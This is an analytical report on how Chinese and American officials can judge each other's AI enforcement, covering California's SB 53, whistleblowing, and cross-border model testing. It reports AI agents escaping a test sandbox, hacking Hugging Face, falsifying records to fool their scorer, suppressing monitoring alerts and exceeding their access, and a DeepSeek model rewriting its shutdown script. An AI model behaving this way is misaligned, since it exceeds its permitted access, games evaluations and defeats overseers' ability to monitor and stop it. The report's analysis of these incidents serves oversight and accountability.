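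If the first Cal OES report mentioned three incidents without further detail, a reader in Beijing could conclude that somebody had used the portal and that officials had read the submissions. Deaths or a billion dollars in damage would probably have made the news, so if no such event were publicly known, the reader could guess that the three were most likely cases of a model deceiving its developer. But the reader would not know whose models were involved, what Cal OES did next, or how many other incidents the companies had not reported.

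The number of unreported incidents matters most for judging enforcement. Say, with invented numbers, that companies report 90% of incidents when they expect California to punish silence, and 30% when they don't. Let λ be the average number of reportable incidents in a year. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of exactly n reports when companies report a fraction p of incidents:

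P(n) = (λp)^n × e^(−λp) / n!

The ratio of the probability for p = 0.9 to the probability for p = 0.3 is 3^n × e^(−0.6λ). A ratio above 1 favours real enforcement. The results below are for a reader who starts out 50% confident that California enforces the reporting duty.

| Incidents the reader thinks happen each year | Confidence after "zero incidents" | Confidence after "three incidents" |
|---|---|---|
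| One every two years | 43% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 57% |
| 10 | under 1% | 6% |

Given a count of three reported incidents in a year, a reader who thinks incidents are rare would be almost convinced that companies are reporting them all, while a reader who expects ten would conclude that companies are hiding most of them. No outsider knows the true rate, and the companies may not know it either, because a developer can't report an incident in which a model successfully deceived it.

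A total of zero is ambiguous for other reasons too. There may have been no incidents, or any incidents may have involved models below the threshold. Cal OES may not have finished reviewing a report before it compiled the total, or a company may have reported under a federal rule instead. The law also forbids Cal OES to include information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which could conceivably exclude an incident altogether.

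Comparing reports would help more than studying one of them. If the attorney general counted six warnings from employees in a year when Cal OES counted no incidents, a reader could reasonably suspect that companies were underreporting incidents, although an employee can warn of a danger that has not yet caused one. From 2028 a reader can also compare California's totals with New York's. The two states define an incident the same way, and a leading model is likely to be in use in both, so most incidents should appear in both totals. A lasting gap would suggest that a company had reported to only one state, or that one office was slower or less careful.

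### Reporting duties in China

China requires faster reporting, but for a different kind of event. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, most companies that run networks must report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour. Serious incidents include leaks of more than a million people's personal data and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. The rules would apply if a hacker stole users' chats from an AI company, but they would not clearly apply if a model falsified its developer's logs without damaging a network or leaking data.

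China's Interim Measures on generative AI also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn or restrict the user and report that too. This second duty could cover an attempt to write malware, so Chinese regulators may well receive reports about dangerous uses. But these reports, like California's, are not public.

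The measures also require every provider to run a complaints channel, and they give users the right to report violations to the government. Jiangsu's office invited such reports during this year's campaign. A national centre under the CAC takes complaints about illegal online content and publishes monthly totals, which in recent years have often exceeded ten million. Foreign readers cannot tell from these totals how many complaints concerned AI, and most are about material that someone found offensive or fraudulent. California's totals, by contrast, will be so small that a single report changes them noticeably.

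China's State Council also issued guidance in 2019 calling for a system of "whistleblowers" inside companies, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations. These measures encourage people to report to Chinese authorities, but talking to a foreign authority can be a crime.

Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, a person who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and life in the worst cases. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, also covers other documents and data relating to "national security and interests". An engineer in Hangzhou who knew that a regulator had approved a model without proper review could not be sure whether the law covered an email about it to an American researcher, and most people in that position would presumably not send one.

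American insiders also risk prosecution if they go directly to the Chinese government. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a federal crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government's benefit, with up to fifteen years in prison. A separate federal law shields people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an American official to report a suspected crime, but it does not mention foreign officials.

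### How an insider's account reaches the other capital

Most insider accounts that reach a rival government come through the press or a court. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on such agreements. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, which anyone in Beijing could read, complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public.

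Some of the signatories stayed anonymous, but Kokotajlo and several others gave their names, had a great deal to lose, and made claims that the companies could contest in public. This makes their accounts better evidence than an anonymous number in an annual report. But their accounts are evidence about the companies, because an employee knows what a company found and whether it told the state, but seldom learns what the attorney general did afterwards. An insider could give direct evidence of poor enforcement by showing, with documents, that they reported a problem to the state and nobody ever contacted them. SB 53 requires companies to update employees who use their internal channels, but it puts no similar duty on the attorney general.

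Better whistleblower protection could reduce what a rival government sees. Employees went to the press partly because the law gave them few other options, and those who trust the attorney general have less reason to call a reporter. If the new channels work well, Beijing may read fewer insider accounts while California is enforcing its law more seriously.

Retaliation suits could make up for some of this. A court complaint names the company, gives dates and describes what the employee reported, and the company has to answer it. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. A trial would test both accounts under oath. But many employment contracts require private arbitration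 of disputes, where the public would see almost nothing. Grassley's bill would forbid companies to require arbitration in advance, but SB 53 does not.

Chinese insiders can also reach the press, though less easily. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning former classmates in a private chat about a new illness resembling SARS. Screenshots of his message spread, and within weeks journalists in China and abroad had told his story. The police withdrew the reprimand in March, after an official inquiry. For a leak about an AI model to spread in the same way, colleagues would have to be willing to pass it on, and the danger would have to be as easy to understand as a contagious illness. A falsified log file would probably be harder for the public to understand.

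### The case for secrecy

A company unsure whether an event qualifies is more likely to report it if the report will stay confidential. Confidentiality also protects details that would help competitors and attackers, such as the description in the falsified-logs report of how the developer monitors its models and how one of them got around the monitoring. From California's point of view, the secrecy is meant to exclude readers in Beijing too.

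Confidentiality does little to encourage candour from a company with something to hide from the state, because SB 53 does not stop the attorney general from using the company's report against it. The American aviation system encourages reporting more strongly. Pilots and controllers send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots and controllers report promptly.

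AI developers would be harder to disguise than airline pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots but California may have only about five large frontier developers. If Cal OES reported that a model had deceived its developer during coding work in May, people in the industry could probably guess which company was involved. This makes it harder to give more detail about incidents.

Cal OES could give more detail about what the state does without describing any model. It could publish how many reports arrived late, how many led officials to ask for more information, and how many it passed to the attorney general. *Trust but Verify* argues that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A reform that does this could also settle how much of the government's response becomes public.

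The internal-use summaries would be the easiest place to start, because they are due on a schedule. If five large developers each owed four summaries a year, a published count of twenty would suggest that all had filed. A count of fourteen would show that some had not filed or had chosen a longer schedule, and Cal OES could give the reason for the shortfall without naming any company. The count would still come from California, but each company would know whether it included their summaries.

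## The Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California's SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, but over the next four months Hugging Face, OpenAI, a team of outside evaluators and the state all published accounts that anyone in Beijing could read.

### The victim's notice and OpenAI's admission

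The earliest public evidence is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company posted on 16 July. Its staff had found an intruder in part of its systems earlier that week and concluded that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the entire intrusion. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which AI model had powered the agents.

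The notice gave readers in Beijing the same information as readers in Washington. A Chinese company was also indirectly involved in the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and ran it on its own machines, so Zhipu did not receive the evidence.

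OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. According to Forlini (2026), it did so only as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. Four days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when the models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

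OpenAI's admission is fairly strong evidence because it damaged the company, though it arguably also advertised how capable its models were. Hugging Face could also have contradicted a false account, since it had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. OpenAI then contributed to Hugging Face's fuller report and gave Hugging Face special access to its cybersecurity models, so Hugging Face's first notice, written before anyone had named a culprit, is the more independent of its two accounts.

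Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. At the end of the month Hugging Face published 23 pages, while OpenAI, as Fortune noted, added seven bullet points to its earlier post. OpenAI wrote there that it had found nothing else as severe, but mentioned in passing that models had got into a few outside accounts during other tests, an early public hint that Hugging Face was not the only case.

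### Why SB 53 did not require a report

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the intrusion was not a critical safety incident under SB 53 because it caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

The first reason settles every part of the definition except the clause on models that deceive their developer. The second reason is less certain, because the exclusion in that clause covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Investigators later found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their actions to mislead the system that scored them. A prosecutor could argue that the test was not designed to provoke this deception. OpenAI could reply that the clause also requires a material increase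 in the risk of a catastrophe, and that the falsification was minor and caused no such increase.

SB 53 might not apply to the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has said only that this one is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it now sells. Outsiders cannot tell from that whether it meets the threshold.

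If the law had covered any breach of a test environment, California's fifteen-day reporting limit would have run from 27 June, when OpenAI's monitoring software first raised an alert about the agents, to 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. New York's 72-hour limit, which takes effect in 2027, would have ended on 30 June, more than a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier warning could have helped an American official intervene, but either report would have been confidential, so Beijing would have learned nothing from it.

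State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but does not think the work is finished.

### Two reports on the same day

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that agents had improvised without permission. They worked out from this material that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

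OpenAI first said in July that the models wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR, an outside evaluator, improved on this explanation by investigating for itself. It concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

METR listed the limits of its investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any information that was not already public. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. It did not check OpenAI's own report. The investigators also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.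 All the underlying records came from OpenAI, so a Chinese analyst would still depend on OpenAI for the data and on METR for its interpretation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's findings and calls the intrusion a "warning shot". Its admissions about the preceding weeks are the most useful parts for judging the company. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent get onto the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's full technical report, the staff who handled the 27 June alert connected it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop. After a second alert on 5 July, the company took the affected system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. It conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

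The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July. METR did not investigate that episode, so the only public account of it comes from OpenAI. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. She found its report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included evidence taken directly from the attacked systems.

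### An incident that outsiders found on a German wiki

On 4 September, nine days after the two reports, a group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had been posting on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the group found about 17,000 posts by the agents. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

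The edit history is the evidence in the case that a rival government could most easily have gathered itself. It was on a public website, and finding it took no subpoena, invitation or inside source. If Chinese analysts had known where to look, they could have found the posts before the Californian authorities heard of them, but they would still have had to connect the posts to OpenAI.

OpenAI said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour by its models as a research matter, to be described in publications such as system cards. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents and promised a framework. Fortune reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough.

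### The subpoena and the complaint

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, some weeks after OpenAI's admission. On 1 October, the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reported that he had subpoenaed OpenAI for information the day before. Beijing could then see that California was using its legal powers, which it usually cannot see when the attorney general works by private letter. It could not see what the subpoena asked for or what OpenAI sent back.

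Other states also pressed the company. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced a coalition of 15. It describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI says the model that drove the intrusion was never meant for release. Official notices can get such details wrong even when their writers have no reason to mislead a foreign reader.

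On 16 November California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices of every kind, and a public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53. Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangered everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet.

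He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. He says the agents' other targets included foreign government databases of sensitive health information, but the introduction to the complaint does not name the country. A government that wondered whether it was the victim could search its own server records without asking Washington or OpenAI, but only a direct alert from another government would tell it where to look.

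Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, outsiders had heard of about a third of them.

Without a definition, it is hard to say how alarming a count of 80 is, because it could include agents that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as agents that attacked a company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an outside organisation that specialises in the subject, had documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving across several major developers. That is about half the number that OpenAI alone apparently admitted to, though METR's criteria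 probably differ from OpenAI's.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his claim that the company answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. He complained at his press conference that the company had not given detailed information on dozens of other incidents (Lecher, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

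### What is alleged and what is established

OpenAI rejects this account, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to "single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since July and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, which lists the technical report, the independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a new disclosure framework. In the passages that Boone and Smalley quote, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the count of 80.

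The reply has some merit. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that this did not mean it had never happened to others, including Chinese developers. Disclosing failures can make a company the easiest one to sue, which may lead competitors to disclose less.

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
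|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR | Established, since the victim and the company responsible agree |
| About 700 agents took part | METR, from OpenAI's records | Well supported, but outsiders cannot recount them |
| OpenAI had warning signs before July | OpenAI | Admitted |
| OpenAI told the state of more than 80 losses of control | California Attorney General's Office | Alleged, though OpenAI knows whether it is true |
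| OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of them | The complaint, as Xinhua reports it | Alleged, and outsiders can partly check it by counting public disclosures |
| OpenAI withheld information under subpoena | California Attorney General's Office | Alleged; OpenAI says it cooperated |
| OpenAI broke California law | California Attorney General's Office | For the court to decide |

Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in the account OpenAI published, its own monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July and its staff made the connection the next day. The state can demand OpenAI's internal messages in the lawsuit, and these should show which version is right.

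A complaint presents one side's case, and California makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not know them first-hand. The complaint still deserves more weight than a press release. The lawyers who sign it certify that they have evidence for its factual claims or expect to obtain it. Unless the judge dismisses the case, OpenAI has to file an answer, and California procedure generally requires a defendant sued by the state to have someone swear to it. OpenAI could also easily expose a false statement about what it told investigators, because it has its own record of the conversation.

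Beijing may never see most of the evidence, because judges often let companies file trade secrets under seal and OpenAI would presumably ask for that. The parties could also settle. The terms would then probably be public, but no court would have ruled on whether the number was 80.

### How the case reached Beijing

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published its English report at 7:53 a.m. Beijing time on 17 November, the afternoon of 16 November in California. The Associated Press story has a timestamp less than two hours earlier. Xinhua reported the count of more than 80, the 27 disclosed incidents, the roughly 700 agents and the penalty of $2,500 per violation. The articles by Boone and Smalley omit the figure of 27, so Xinhua's readers were better informed on this point.

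The report is factual in tone and quotes no Chinese official, but its omissions would matter to a Chinese analyst. It mentions the subpoena but not Bonta's allegation that OpenAI had barely answered it, which is the part of the complaint most relevant to California's ability to enforce anything. It also omits the foreign health databases. It repeats Hugging Face's explanation that the agents were after the answers to a test without mentioning that METR had offered a different one in August. The first two missing details are in the complaint, which is on the attorney general's website.

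The lawsuit provided information sooner and in more detail than anything California has promised to publish under SB 53. Cal OES's first annual summary is not due until January 2027 and will not name companies. The lawsuit named OpenAI, gave dates and described what investigators had received, in a document that OpenAI has every reason to attack.

### What the suit reveals about California's enforcement

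In one respect, the case should raise a Chinese observer's opinion of California. The state sued a leading American AI company over the danger of its models, and the three parties that made the facts public had different interests. Hugging Face wanted to explain a breach to its users, METR wanted to understand the agents and keep its access to companies, and Bonta wants to win the lawsuit. Collusion is therefore unlikely to explain the points on which their accounts agree. No reporting rule in either country had produced evidence as good about a loss of control.

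The suit is weaker evidence of how California treats less famous incidents. The break-in made headlines for months, so even an attorney general with little interest in AI might have sued. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a diligent attorney general would have sued with probability 0.8 and one who only wanted publicity with probability 0.4, an observer who was initially 50 percent confident that the attorney general was diligent would become 67 percent confident after the suit. If the suit had instead concerned a violation that nobody outside the company knew about until the office found it, and the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.01, the same observer would become 91 percent confident. As far as outsiders know, California has not brought a public case against a frontier developer over a violation that the office uncovered in this way.

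The penalties may also be modest. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, they would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. The orders Bonta wants are probably a greater threat to OpenAI, because they would require it to change how it tests models and give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful.

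On a less flattering reading, the case mainly shows how little the regulator could see. Nothing in the public record suggests that California knew of the intrusion before Hugging Face and OpenAI announced it. Volunteers brought the wiki posts to light. By Bonta's account, 47 days after the subpoena his office had received mostly material that anyone could read online. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, and the state apparently cannot verify it.

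OpenAI gave three invited researchers from METR about 1,300 detailed records and six days in its offices. If the complaint is accurate, it gave California's attorney general much less, even though the attorney general had subpoena power. The difference makes sense from OpenAI's side, because it could redact METR's report and METR could not fine it. But as a result, the best account of the intrusion came from researchers who worked on OpenAI's terms and had no authority to order changes.

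Some of this criticism is too harsh. Companies routinely object to subpoenas and negotiate over them, and seven weeks is a short time for a dispute about trade secrets. Bonta also had a reason to make OpenAI's answers sound thin, since his case is stronger if the company appears to have stonewalled. Suing gave the state another way to get information, because both sides in a civil lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. If the court orders OpenAI to produce the full list of incidents, the state will have shown that it can get information a company wanted to withhold.

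Both readings seem largely right, because they concern different abilities. California has shown that it will act against a powerful company once it has the facts, but not that it can get them unless a victim, a volunteer or the company itself provides them. The case gives a Chinese official some reason to believe that California would punish a publicly known disaster. It gives much less reason to believe that California would notice a dangerous experiment inside a company, because most of the 80 incidents apparently left no public sign.

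Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. This comes closer to SB 53's clause on deception than the Hugging Face intrusion did, because the agents were apparently doing ordinary work, not undergoing a test designed to provoke them. If the first annual figure from Cal OES shows no critical safety incidents for 2026, a reader in Beijing can infer that the company or the state judged that this event did not count, unless a report of it was still under review.

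## What each side learns from the other's AI products

Most of the incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI happened inside the company, where foreign officials could not see them. A finished product is much easier to examine. A government can download a rival country's model or open an account and test what the AI will and won't do, without relying on a regulator's or developer's word.

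What the government can learn depends on how the developer releases the model. An open-weight model runs on the tester's own computers, so the tester can repeat an experiment a year later or modify the model without the developer interfering. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the tester sees only the answers that get through the developer's filters, and the developer can change the model or close the account at any time.

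Washington can learn more from Chinese AI products than Beijing can from American ones. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, whereas the strongest American models are hosted services. Washington also has more need to run its own tests, because Chinese companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those results were available by launch day.

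### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing for the US government. The table lists five of its evaluations, latest first.

| Model | Published | Capability | Safeguards or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 23 July 2026 | Well below the best American models at hacking | Did not stop offensive hacking tasks |
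| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, now Z.ai) | 8 July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | Refused most openly malicious requests, but no exploit-building tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Not covered |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 12 December 2025 | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English |
| Earlier DeepSeek models | 30 September 2025 | Behind American models | Repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models |

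CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The best models ran code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

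The other test simulated an attack on a company network with no active defenders. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be under 1 percent or over 40 percent.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the testers first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to confirm they had set the model up correctly. The model then refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models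 did, though less often than other Chinese models.

The DeepSeek test shows why a government might not want to rely on a developer's figures. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, using nine benchmarks, two of which were not public. CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the scale it used,

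odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by 10^1.15, or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

Chinese officials have reason to doubt CAISI's motives. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates". But Chinese researchers have the same weights and can rerun ExploitBench. CAISI keeps its programming test, PortBench, private so that developers can't train on the questions, which also makes the results harder for Beijing to check. Scores on public tests can vary too. CAISI reported an ExploitBench score of 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 in its assessment of that model and 24 percent in the Kimi K3 results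 two weeks later, without explaining the difference.

### What the tests reveal about Chinese rules

Chinese regulation shows most clearly in how the models handle political content. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about sensitive topics in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. A DeepSeek model from 2025 scored about the same in Chinese.

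One would expect this if Chinese developers prepare their models for the CAC's test questions on political topics. Censorship of the training data could also explain it. Censors have already removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so a model that learned Chinese from it might repeat official views even if no regulator had ever tested it. CAISI asked GPT-5 the same questions, but this helps only a little in separating the two explanations, because OpenAI presumably trained that model on a different mix of Chinese text.

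Open weights allow a better check. Some Chinese developers also publish the "base" version of a model, from before the final training that shapes its answers. If the base version discusses a forbidden subject freely and the finished one avoids it, the developer must have changed the model's behaviour on purpose. If several competing companies did this even though it made their answers somewhat worse, that would be fairly strong evidence of a rule that they all expect the state to enforce.

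CAISI's figures can't be compared with the 90 percent pass mark in the Chinese filing test, because a model can pass by avoiding a subject without agreeing with the party about it. The Chinese regulator also assesses a service, while CAISI usually tests the weights. A company can meet part of its duty with filters that a foreign tester who downloads the weights won't see.

Filters can greatly change a model's behaviour. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 40 percent of trials without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them. An American official who tested only the weights would therefore get a good idea of what people abroad can do with the model, but a worse idea of what the CAC requires inside China. To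 learn about those requirements, the official would need an account on the Chinese service, which often requires a mainland phone number.

On dangerous capabilities, the tests show more about what Chinese rules omit than what they require. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, so by July regulators had apparently not required Moonshot to make the model refuse such work.

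### Whether a company chose a safeguard

Three months later, Moonshot released a successor and announced that it had made the model worse at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. Anyone can download the model from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, just holding it in memory would take about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which is easy for a government but difficult for most universities.

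American testers could run ExploitBench on the new model and compare its score with the old one's 32 percent. A clearly lower score would support Moonshot's claim, but it would not show why the company made the change, because the model would behave the same way whatever the reason. Officials in Beijing may have asked for it. Moonshot may have been embarrassed by the British and American results, worried about customers abroad, or thought it was the right thing to do.

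On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of how it manages severe risks. According to ChinaTechNews, a model cleared for DeepSeek's hosted service will now need separate approval from the company before its weights are released. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones. If a strong model's weights then stay unpublished, Washington will know that, but not whether DeepSeek or the government made the decision.

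A safeguard is more likely to result from a government order if several rivals adopt it in the same month. The same is true if it appears in the Chinese version of a product but not in the version for foreigners, because Chinese rules apply only to the Chinese version.

### Checking an AI label

China's labelling rules are a clearer case, because the government has published what companies must do and compliance can be checked in each file. Since 1 September 2025, services have had to put a visible mark on AI-generated content that could mislead people, such as realistic images and cloned voices. They must also record the provider's name or code and a reference number in a hidden mark in the file's metadata.

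An embassy employee in Beijing could check in a few minutes whether a popular app labels the pictures it generates. The employee would generate a picture, look for the visible mark, and open the metadata with a free tool to see whether the code belongs to the company that runs the app. Uploading the picture to a social platform would test whether the platform looks for the hidden mark and labels the post when it finds one, as the rules require.

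A missing visible mark does not prove a breach. The rules let a provider supply a file without one to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, as long as the provider keeps a record for six months. That exception does not cover the hidden mark, so checking for the hidden mark is the better test.

If the employee generates five files on each of 20 services and finds that six of the 100 lack a hidden mark, the overall failure rate is probably between 2 and 13 percent. How the failures are spread across services matters more than the rate. If five of the six came from one service, its operator is probably ignoring the rule, while six failures on six different services look more like technical faults.

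Published tests of this kind on Chinese services are hard to find, although they would cost almost nothing. The best public evidence of missing labels comes from the CAC, which named three ByteDance products for the offence in April 2026. Someone who had been saving a file from each product every week could have tested enforcement by checking whether labels appeared in the days after the notice. A sudden change in all three would be hard to explain without the regulator's action. Comparing the Chinese and overseas versions of an app would also help, though less than it did before the EU and California adopted their own labelling rules.

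### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers also test models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a state research institute, has run since April 2024. The tests it describes cover Chinese models. Concordia AI runs a public monitoring project that has covered American models too.

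Testers in China have worse access than CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so a laboratory there has to use an account abroad or a reseller, and either company may close the account. CAISI tested American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and Beijing cannot arrange that. A Chinese laboratory can do what it likes with American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but these are weaker than the hosted models.

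Even a perfect test of a model would reveal little about whether California enforces SB 53, because the law requires developers to publish documents and does not require a model to refuse anything. A test could still expose a false document. If a company's transparency report said its model almost never helps with a certain kind of attack, and a laboratory in Shanghai got that help half the time, the laboratory would have found a possible breach that others could confirm. The attorney general's response would then be evidence of whether California enforces the law.

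### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 a government order stopped a leading AI product, and hundreds of millions of people could see it happen. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic said they were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

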